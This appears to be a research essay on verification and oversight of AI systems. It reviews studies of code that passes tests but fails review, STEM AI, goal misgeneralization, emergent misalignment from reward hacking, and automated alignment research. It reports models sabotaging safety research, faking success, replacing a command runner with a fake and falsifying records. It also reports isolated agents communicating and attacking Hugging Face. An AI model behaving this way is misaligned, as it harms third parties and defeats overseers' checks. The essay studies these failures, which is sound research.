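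All four grandmasters improved, but each percentage is based on 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. There was no control group, so the second set may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study shows that experts can come to agree with AlphaZero more often. An overseer also has to notice when the system is wrong, and none of the puzzles tested that.

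Professional Go offers a larger but less controlled test. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured the "strategic tension" of professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's win, and then stayed above its old level. Professionals now come close to the engine Leela Zero on this measure.

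AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, because the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, so high tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Professionals still make more mistakes as a complicated game goes on, while the engines' error rates stay low. Cerioli and colleagues also cite earlier research linking AI to better and more original moves in board games, though some of it found players converging on fewer patterns. People have learned from engines, but Shin Jin-seo still wanted a two-stone head start against KataGo.

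### Testing oversight outside games

The method used against KataGo should also work for any failure that a program can recognize, such as deleting a file without permission or changing the tests that score a model's code. The success rates measured by OpenAI and by Engels and colleagues probably won't apply to other tasks. They varied widely between tasks even within each study, and nobody has a theory that predicts them for a new task.

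To test other fields, researchers would have to repeat the experiments with questions whose answers they know and the overseers don't. For example, doctors could judge diagnoses from old medical cases with help from honest advisers, dishonest advisers or none, and each patient's later history would show who was right. Researchers should include overseers with different levels of expertise, because the two deception chess games weakly suggest that the size of the gap in expertise matters. They should also count how often overseers reject good advice, because an overseer who trusts no one avoids being fooled but also gets no help.

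A good result on old cases may not carry over to cases whose outcome never becomes known, since those may be harder or call for a different kind of judgment. Researchers could estimate how well results carry over by training overseers on one kind of case and testing them on another, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues did with their filter, but they can check the result only on cases whose outcome eventually becomes known.

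## Domains without automatic verifiers

A patient's later history can settle a disputed diagnosis, but nothing comparable shows whether someone should have left a job. Many tasks people give to AI systems fall between these two cases. A computer may check only part of the work, it may take years to learn whether an answer was right, or people may disagree about what a good answer is.

### What makes a task easy to check

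In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. It takes a second to propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but researchers would need years to find out whether it is good for people.

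Wei argues that developers can train AI more easily on a task with these properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The check has little noise, so its scores closely follow the quality of the solutions.
5. The score is graded, so it ranks solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

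A password check shows why graded scores help. It is fast and never wrong, but a failed guess gives no hint about what would be closer, so a system can only keep guessing. Developers can often improve a check in advance, for example by preparing an answer key or writing thorough tests.

Wei calls the link between checking and training "verifier's law", and he expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also thinks benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, and we can't tell from it how much easy checking mattered.

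Once a system is better at a task than the people judging it, the check on its work also has to survive optimization, meaning high scores must still indicate good work after the system has searched hard for them. AlphaFold's confidence score did not meet this requirement when Wicky and colleagues optimized protein sequences against it.

The check also has to cover everything the user cares about. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or whether engineers can add features next year. An expert might notice these problems by reading the code, but only if it is simple enough to follow.

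### Ten domains compared

| Domain | What people or programs can check | Time needed | What the check leaves out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Who won under the rules | Under a second | Weaknesses in positions that rarely come up | Few |
| Formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Seconds to hours | Whether the statement means what its author intended | Partial check |
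| Code with tests | Whether the program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Seconds to minutes | Other inputs, security and readability | Partial check |
| Protein structure | Whether predicted atoms match measured ones | Seconds with a measurement, months or years without one | Other shapes, and behavior in a living cell | Slow check |
| Drug effects | Whether treated patients in a trial did better than the others | Years | Rare or late side effects, and patients unlike those in the trial | Slow check |
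| Maintainable software | Whether maintainers accept the code, and what later changes cost | Minutes for a review, years for the costs | Future needs that nobody foresaw | Partial and slow |
| Forecasting | Whether the event happened | Days to decades | Whether the reasoning was good or the forecaster was lucky | Slow check |
| Scientific judgment | Whether experts accept a result and others can repeat it | Weeks to years | What a better choice of question would have found | Partial and slow, with some disagreement |
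| Law and policy | Whether a court upheld a decision, or an outcome changed | Months to decades | What another policy would have done, and whether the goal was right | Disagreement |
| Ethical advice | Whether the facts are right and the reasoning is consistent | Minutes to days | Whether the advice is right | Disagreement |

When a check is slow, time and money can help. If a drug trial takes five years, a system that learns from trials gets two rounds of feedback per decade, however many trials it runs at once. Researchers can get feedback sooner by testing the drug in a laboratory, but they are then testing a narrower question. Li notes that a laboratory result can support a drug hypothesis under the conditions of the test without showing that the drug is a proven therapy.

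Forecasting offers a better shortcut, because developers can ask a model about events that have already happened and score its answers immediately, as long as its training text doesn't reveal the outcomes. The questions also need clear answers. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* points out that people can insure against rain tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish only whether it rained.

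To fix a partial check, developers have to add checks for whatever it misses, and they may not know what that is. Waiting longer doesn't help. Partial checks can also be too strict, as some software tests are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* attributes some of this strictness to programmers writing tests to confirm one particular change.

Software maintenance is hard to measure even after the fact. Researchers can track how long AI-written code survives in a project, but *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that their conclusions depend on how they measure survival.

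More data can't settle a disagreement about goals. After a city raises its minimum wage, economists might agree that workers' pay rose by 8 percent and that 1 percent of them lost their jobs, and still disagree about whether the change was worth it. Developers can train a model on ratings or rubrics for such questions, but the model then learns the values of whoever wrote them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

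If checking work is generally easier than producing it, people could give hard tasks to a more capable system and check the results. Many people believe checking is easier, but John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the general claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*.

The belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes partly from computer science, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. Wentworth points out that this applies only to problems that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will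 stop.

One commenter replied that a customer who wanted such a program could reject any whose behavior wasn't obvious. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need to measure a pile of 6.0000001 inches precisely, and can just ask for a taller one. Such a customer is a sound but incomplete verifier, because they reject some good work along with the bad.

The producer can also supply evidence that makes a claim easier to check. According to Computer Things, a newsletter about software, a computer can check the claim that a program stops within a stated number of steps by running it for that many steps. Confirming that 8,051 is the product of two primes is also much easier when someone supplies 83 and 97. But this works only where such evidence exists. A drug company, for example, can't attach a short proof that its drug is safe.

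A defender of Wentworth's argument replied that checking becomes hard when someone tries to fool the checker, or when a property must hold for every possible input. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. The first commenter answered that authors can't avoid every error either, and that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is enough for people to delegate work.

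The most promising idea in the discussion was to have AI systems help with checking. Security holes in large programs are hard to find but usually easy to confirm, because an engineer can try the attack. One system could therefore look for holes in another's code, and people would only need to confirm them. Another commenter objected that fixing every hole the system reports doesn't show that none remain.

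It is also unclear how often people would struggle to confirm a real flaw even after someone had explained it. One participant pointed to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers explain the flaws in each other's cases. This is weak evidence, since jurors may also misunderstand or ignore their instructions. Another participant, who had looked at entries from a contest to hide malicious behavior in code, thought laypeople could recognize the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out. This is better evidence, but it may not apply to a system much larger than a contest entry.

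Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a formal version of the claim for statements about programs. They consider whether a program can do a task at all, not how long it takes. If there are finitely many possible statements, finding the true ones and checking proposed ones are equivalent problems, because a program that can check statements can go through the whole list. If there are infinitely many, finding the true ones is harder than checking. This result doesn't contradict Wentworth's example, which compares different tasks.

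In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that Paul Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make delegation workable in most fields. A commenter objected that "easier than producing" doesn't mean "easy". If a design takes 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 hours to check, checking is ten times easier but still impossible for someone with only a week. Another participant, writing about delegating alignment work, argued that a single property both essential and hard to check is enough to cause trouble.

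Both sides are right about some tasks, so the general claim is a poor guide to any particular task. It matters more whether the people responsible have the resources to do the check, and whether the check still works on outputs that a system has optimized to pass it.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured the gap between passing tests and producing usable code. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. In 38 percent of attempts, the model's code passed all the programmers' tests, which the model could not see.

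The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the programmers' tests had missed. The researchers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time people had needed for a whole task.

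That sample was small, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed both limitations. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

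The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a rate of 34 percent would score 50. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

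Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. The tests therefore missed ordinary bugs as well as qualities they weren't meant to measure.

The true gap may be smaller. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check, the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only 1 of 27 problems, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many overly strict tests among the hardest problems. The models also couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human programmers normally can. The newest model dates from 2025. METR doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit.

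There was some sign that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than scores from maintainers. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

Automatic scoring can also make models look worse than they are. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that benchmarks favor tasks a model can attempt cheaply and quickly. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with longer, more realistic tasks.

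### Research that its original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on work that no program can score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

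For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing resources. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

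Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, and dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect unfamiliar data from the model's internal activity, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method would work. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

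The agents could also ask another AI system for reviews. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that current models may judge research better than they do it, so developers could use their judgments as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything. A reviewer that works on ordinary drafts might also fail once a model has been trained to score well with it, as some rubric graders did.

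Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without people. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures.

The study doesn't show why the agents failed. One plausible cause is that training had no verifier for research judgment, but these projects were also much longer than most tasks that models train on.

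Ordinary peer review would have been a noisier check. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Both figures would hold if, for example, each committee accepted 250 of 1,000 papers and 125 were on both lists, because the committees would then disagree about 250. A model trained on such decisions would often receive the wrong reward for a good paper.

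### Proofs about software

A formal proof can cover every possible input, so it could find bugs that tests miss. In a New York Times article, Cade Metz reports that the start-up &Truth and several other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, want to use AI and Lean to verify the world's software. Experts can verify software by hand, but it takes them years, and the companies hope to do it in hours or days. First, someone has to write a specification, a formal description of how the program should behave.

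Even a program that sorts numbers needs a careful specification. In this example, each row adds a requirement to the ones above it:

| Requirement | Unwanted program that meets every requirement so far |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Returns an empty list, whatever the input |
| The output is a rearrangement of the input | Tries every possible order until it finds the right one |
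| The program finishes quickly | Sorts the list and sends a copy to a stranger |

The program in the second row is correct but useless for long lists. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion per second could take 77 years. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that each program meets its specification, because the mistake is in what the designer left out of the specification.

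Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, similarly argues that a machine can check only the facts that someone chose to state, and that two people are unlikely to choose exactly the same facts for the same system.

Specifications are most useful for properties that almost every program needs. For example, attackers often exploit programs that write too much into memory and corrupt other data. Engineers can define this fault once and reuse the definition, and a proof that a program doesn't have it is valuable even if the program has other faults. Specifying everything a payroll system should do is much harder, because that depends on tax law, employment contracts and how people use the system. Metz notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong.

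Some specifications also require a choice that people disagree about. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its lending program is fair to two groups of applicants. One definition of fairness requires the same approval rate for both groups, and another requires the program to approve exactly the applicants who would repay. If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other would repay, no program can satisfy both definitions. Lean could check a proof that a program satisfies either definition, but the bank would still have to decide which to use.

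## Whether alignment difficulty concentrates where verifiers are missing

Alignment above human level may be hard mainly where no verifier exists. The best argument for this claim is that a sound verifier rejects wrong outputs however capable the system that produced them, so people can use superhuman work without knowing how the system reasons or what its goals are. For example, anyone can check the large cap set that FunSearch found without knowing anything about FunSearch. Similarly, a bank that has a machine-checked proof about its lending program doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the program. If the specification covers everything the bank cares about, the proof is just as good when it comes from a system whose goal is to ruin the bank.

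On tasks with a sound verifier, a more capable system just produces more outputs that pass, but on tasks without one, it may also get better at producing work that only looks good. If alignment difficulty is concentrated in tasks without verifiers, alignment researchers should focus on those tasks, and developers can postpone much of the problem by keeping their most advanced systems away from them.

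### Restricting advanced AI to technical problems

Evan Hubinger calls one version of this proposal "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

The main safety advantage is that the model would learn very little about people, so it would be much less able to deceive them. It could still be extremely valuable. Hubinger thinks progress on problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI.

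But he doubts that restricting a system to technical problems is enough to make it safe. He expects that if training could continue without limit, the STEM AI that scored best would have goals that conflict with people's. The proposal therefore relies on the model never considering anything outside its technical problems. Even a model that met this condition might design another that didn't.

A STEM AI also couldn't do most of the work people want from AI, including alignment research, because its safety comes from not thinking about people. It might make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

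AlphaFold is fairly close to what Hubinger described, since it learned from protein sequences and structures. But the language models that now lead in mathematics were first trained on enormous amounts of human text. Even if a developer gave such a model only mathematics problems, it would still contain a great deal of information about people, so most of the safety advantage would be gone.

### Checkable outputs and freedom to act

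STEM AI combines two restrictions. The model works on problems whose answers people can often check, and it has no business outside those problems. Many systems have only one of these properties:

| | Confined to its task | Able to act in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check the output** | Chess engine | Coding agent |
| **No program can check the output** | Policy adviser | Autonomous research system |

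A chess engine can only make legal moves, so the worst it can do is lose. An AI policy adviser that only writes reports can't carry out its recommendations, but officials can, so restricting what the system can do offers less protection than it does in chess. An autonomous research system chooses its own experiments, runs them with real money and equipment, and reaches conclusions that may take experts months to assess.

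Coding agents are the best test of the claim. Software tests or a formal proof can check the program an agent delivers, but to write it, the agent has to run commands, install software and often use the internet. It could deliver a flawless program and copy a customer's passwords along the way. If missing verifiers are the main source of difficulty, a coding agent with good tests should be almost as easy to align as a chess engine, and much easier than a policy adviser.

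A system's place in the table can change even when its task doesn't. A language model playing chess belongs with the chess engine if it can only submit moves, but with the coding agent if it can also use the computer that runs the game. Several models with that access have tried to cheat.

### Goals that a verifier can't distinguish

The main objection to the claim is that a verifier checks a system's output, but not its conduct or goals. Goal misgeneralization can occur even with a perfect verifier, because more than one goal can earn full reward in training.

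Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with a verifier that makes no errors and that the agent can't tamper with. An agent whose goal is to write correct programs will earn full reward, and so will an agent whose goal is to make the verifier report success, because writing correct programs is the only way to get that report. Training therefore doesn't favor either one. Later, a customer gives the agent a task on a computer where it can edit the tests. The first agent fixes the program, while the second edits the tests. A better verifier during training would not have revealed this difference, because both agents produced the same outputs.

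Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains why this is especially worrying in agents that plan ahead. Such an agent judges a plan by a learned estimate of how good it is. The actual reward comes only after the agent acts, and training then corrects the estimate. This works well if the plan was a bad chess move, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward. Byrnes compares the agent to people who avoid an addictive drug because they have learned to judge taking it as a bad idea, even though they would find it rewarding if they took it.

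### When cheating on code spreads

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the Anthropic team used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose verifiers had loopholes. Models that learned to use the loopholes also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims.

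The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added an instruction during training that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models still cheated on the coding tasks, but the cheating no longer spread to other behavior. A plausible explanation is that models learn to act like a bad character when they cheat against instructions, but not when they have permission.

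These results partly support the claim that alignment difficulty concentrates where verifiers are missing, because the verifiers had loopholes and sound ones would not have rewarded cheating. When Jose and Stastny trained a model on a version of their tasks without loopholes, they saw no comparable rise in misalignment. But inoculation prompting also supports the objection. Models learned to cheat on the same tests with or without the added instruction, yet they behaved differently outside those tests, so the verifier's scores don't determine what else a model learns from being rewarded.

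Other groups have had mixed results when they tried to reproduce the spread:

- **UK AI Security Institute:** Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four open models. In one test, the model was a trading assistant that could gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague. Two small Olmo models that had read about the loopholes before training did this in 65 and 39 percent of trials. Across all six tests, their average rates of misconduct were only 12.8 and 10.0 percent, and some other models that cheated hardly misbehaved at all.
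- **Redwood Research:** Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it in their models.
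- **MATS fellowship:** Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two larger models, which discovered the loopholes for themselves. One model even replaced the program that runs commands with a fake that always reported success. But training caused essentially no misconduct in the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general tendency to misbehave, though they can't rule out that their training was too weak. A commenter on their post mentioned several earlier, unpublished attempts that had failed to make cheating on code lead to wider misconduct. If that's right, the published studies make this effect look more common than it is. It does happen, but often it doesn't, and nobody can yet predict which models will be affected.

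### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in which a program checked whether each agent had completed its task. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

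In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR. They concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A mistake in the tests had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

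Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of how they had reached those answers and reject any they had not obtained legitimately. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built such a check. Because of this belief, the agents did extensive research on how to falsify their records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

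The harm went beyond a misleading test score, because the agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with their tasks. A stricter scorer might not have helped, since the agents already thought they faced one and responded by trying harder to deceive it. Still, the tests did not represent good verification well, because many tasks had no honest solution. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards. The account of their motives is approximate, because the investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

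A defender of the claim could reply that good conduct also lacks a complete verifier. Programs can check parts of it, for example by blocking forbidden connections or recording which files an agent changes, but they can't recognize every harmful action. This reply preserves the claim but makes it much less useful. Developers could infer from the original version that tasks with verifiers were fairly safe. Under the revised version, a coding agent is hard to align even if its tests are perfect, because it can do things the tests don't cover.

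### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes a way to extend training to many tasks that now lack a verifier. They point out that the world is full of quantities a system could learn from, such as profits, exam results and health measurements. A neural network would combine these into a reward that suits the user's request. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would correct the reward if it turned out to be wrong.

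Byrnes agrees that future AI systems will learn mostly from experience, but he thinks this plan for aligning them would fail. An agent could raise the user's step count by attaching their tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing them to exercise. It could drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. Even when these measurements are accurate, they are still proxies for what the user wants.

User feedback would quickly deal with the paint shaker. It would do less about harm that the user doesn't notice or that falls on someone else. Feedback is also a human rating, so a capable agent might learn to satisfy the user without serving the user's interests, as the question-answering models did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

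Developers already fix bad rewards by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can plan well enough to anticipate it. An agent with the wrong goal would then have a reason to behave well while developers were watching. He is almost certain that if an agent that can plan this well seemed kind, it would only be pretending, unless someone invents a better reward. He doesn't think the same of today's language models, because they take much of their behavior from human text.

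His prediction concerns systems that don't exist yet, and he seems overconfident in it. But his argument doesn't depend on whether tasks have verifiers, because an agent with a perfectly measured reward could behave well for the same strategic reason as one with a poor proxy.

### Which alignment research people can evaluate

Alignment research is a particularly important case because AI systems that could do it reliably could help solve the remaining problems, including those of more powerful systems. But if people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they may rely on mistaken assurances when they build those systems.

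Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Type of research | Example | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy | A quantitative score |
| Empirical science | Finding out why a model became sycophantic | Experiments, predictions and some judgment |
| Conceptual research | Arguing that a future system would be safe | Thinking and debate |

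He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work, because people have a good record of evaluating it in fields such as physics and biology. Their record on conceptual questions is much weaker, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

People normally judge research partly by what they know about its source, such as whether a colleague is honest and careful. Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the evaluation of its work has to be more reliable than for a person's. One alternative is to study how systems behave on tasks that people can check, and use this to predict their behavior on tasks that people can't. This would require ruling out goal misgeneralization.

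Carlsmith thinks all this could be solved in stages. Automated empirical researchers could run many experiments on methods of oversight, and people could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that the first step doesn't require any major conceptual advances.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

There is now good evidence that AI can do the most measurable part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on three to five benchmarks.

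The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes neglecting one of them more than an ordinary average does. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53 percent but the geometric mean is zero.

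Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours aligning an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

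Claude's methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts per problem. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 percent on average. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's result, and Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over it at 20 percent.

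Even with objective scores, the researchers had to watch how the agents worked. They used another copy of Opus 4.8 to read the agents' code and reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had tested the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. Others disguised training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

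### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers already knew how to measure the ten problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

The study also shows how harm can go undetected. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. But the best method for each of the ten problems lowered the model's score on the instruction-following test, one of three ability tests. For five of the problems, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods passed because the test was too small to reliably detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the losses may be noise, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be a coincidence.

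A model can do well on direct tests of a belief and still respond badly to later training. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. In tests before it learned to cheat on code, the model described reward hacking favorably, even when the researchers argued against it. Afterward, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The experiment used one model and a fairly small amount of text.

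*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that such undetected errors will be worse in automated research than in human research. Training an agent to satisfy reviewers removes the mistakes they catch, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they tend to miss. Agents that share training data and parameters may also repeat the same mistake across many studies. A developer who treats those studies as independent evidence will then be too confident that a system is safe, even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong.

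Researchers can also struggle to tell what an automated project has done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon. People who read the records often got the wrong impression. The agents also tended to misunderstand the spirit of a task when the researchers reduced it to a score.

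### Learned judges and transfer

Some researchers expect progress on measurable tasks to help with tasks that can't be measured. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project in which Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Anthropic concluded that a general solution to this problem would let AI systems take on research that no program can score. The project used a version of the problem in which the researchers could measure how well the strong model had done. Like the chess experiments on weak supervision, it left open whether a method found that way would also work without known answers.

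Learned judges are the other main hope. A model trained to evaluate research might help people find errors they would miss, and even an imperfect judge could be useful if people checked its objections. But rubric graders became less reliable as models trained against them, and debate and other forms of oversight have had very uneven results. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that using AI to supervise other AI is unlikely to help with the reinforcement learning agents he expects.

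Economic incentives are another argument for optimism. Companies want AI to design products and cure diseases, and that work is also hard to evaluate, so Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into better evaluation. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that developers may even have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems. The evidence so far gives this limited support. In CheatBench's board games, some very capable models never tried to cheat but others usually did, so developers can greatly reduce the problem but don't have to solve it before a model becomes highly capable.

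Companies also have the strongest incentive to fix failures that customers notice, and a system that misbehaves only when nobody can check may not lose them any sales. Carlsmith's own worry is that companies may automate AI research before they learn to evaluate work in other sciences, because AI research has many quantitative scores. Better evaluation methods could then arrive too late to help align the systems that need them most.
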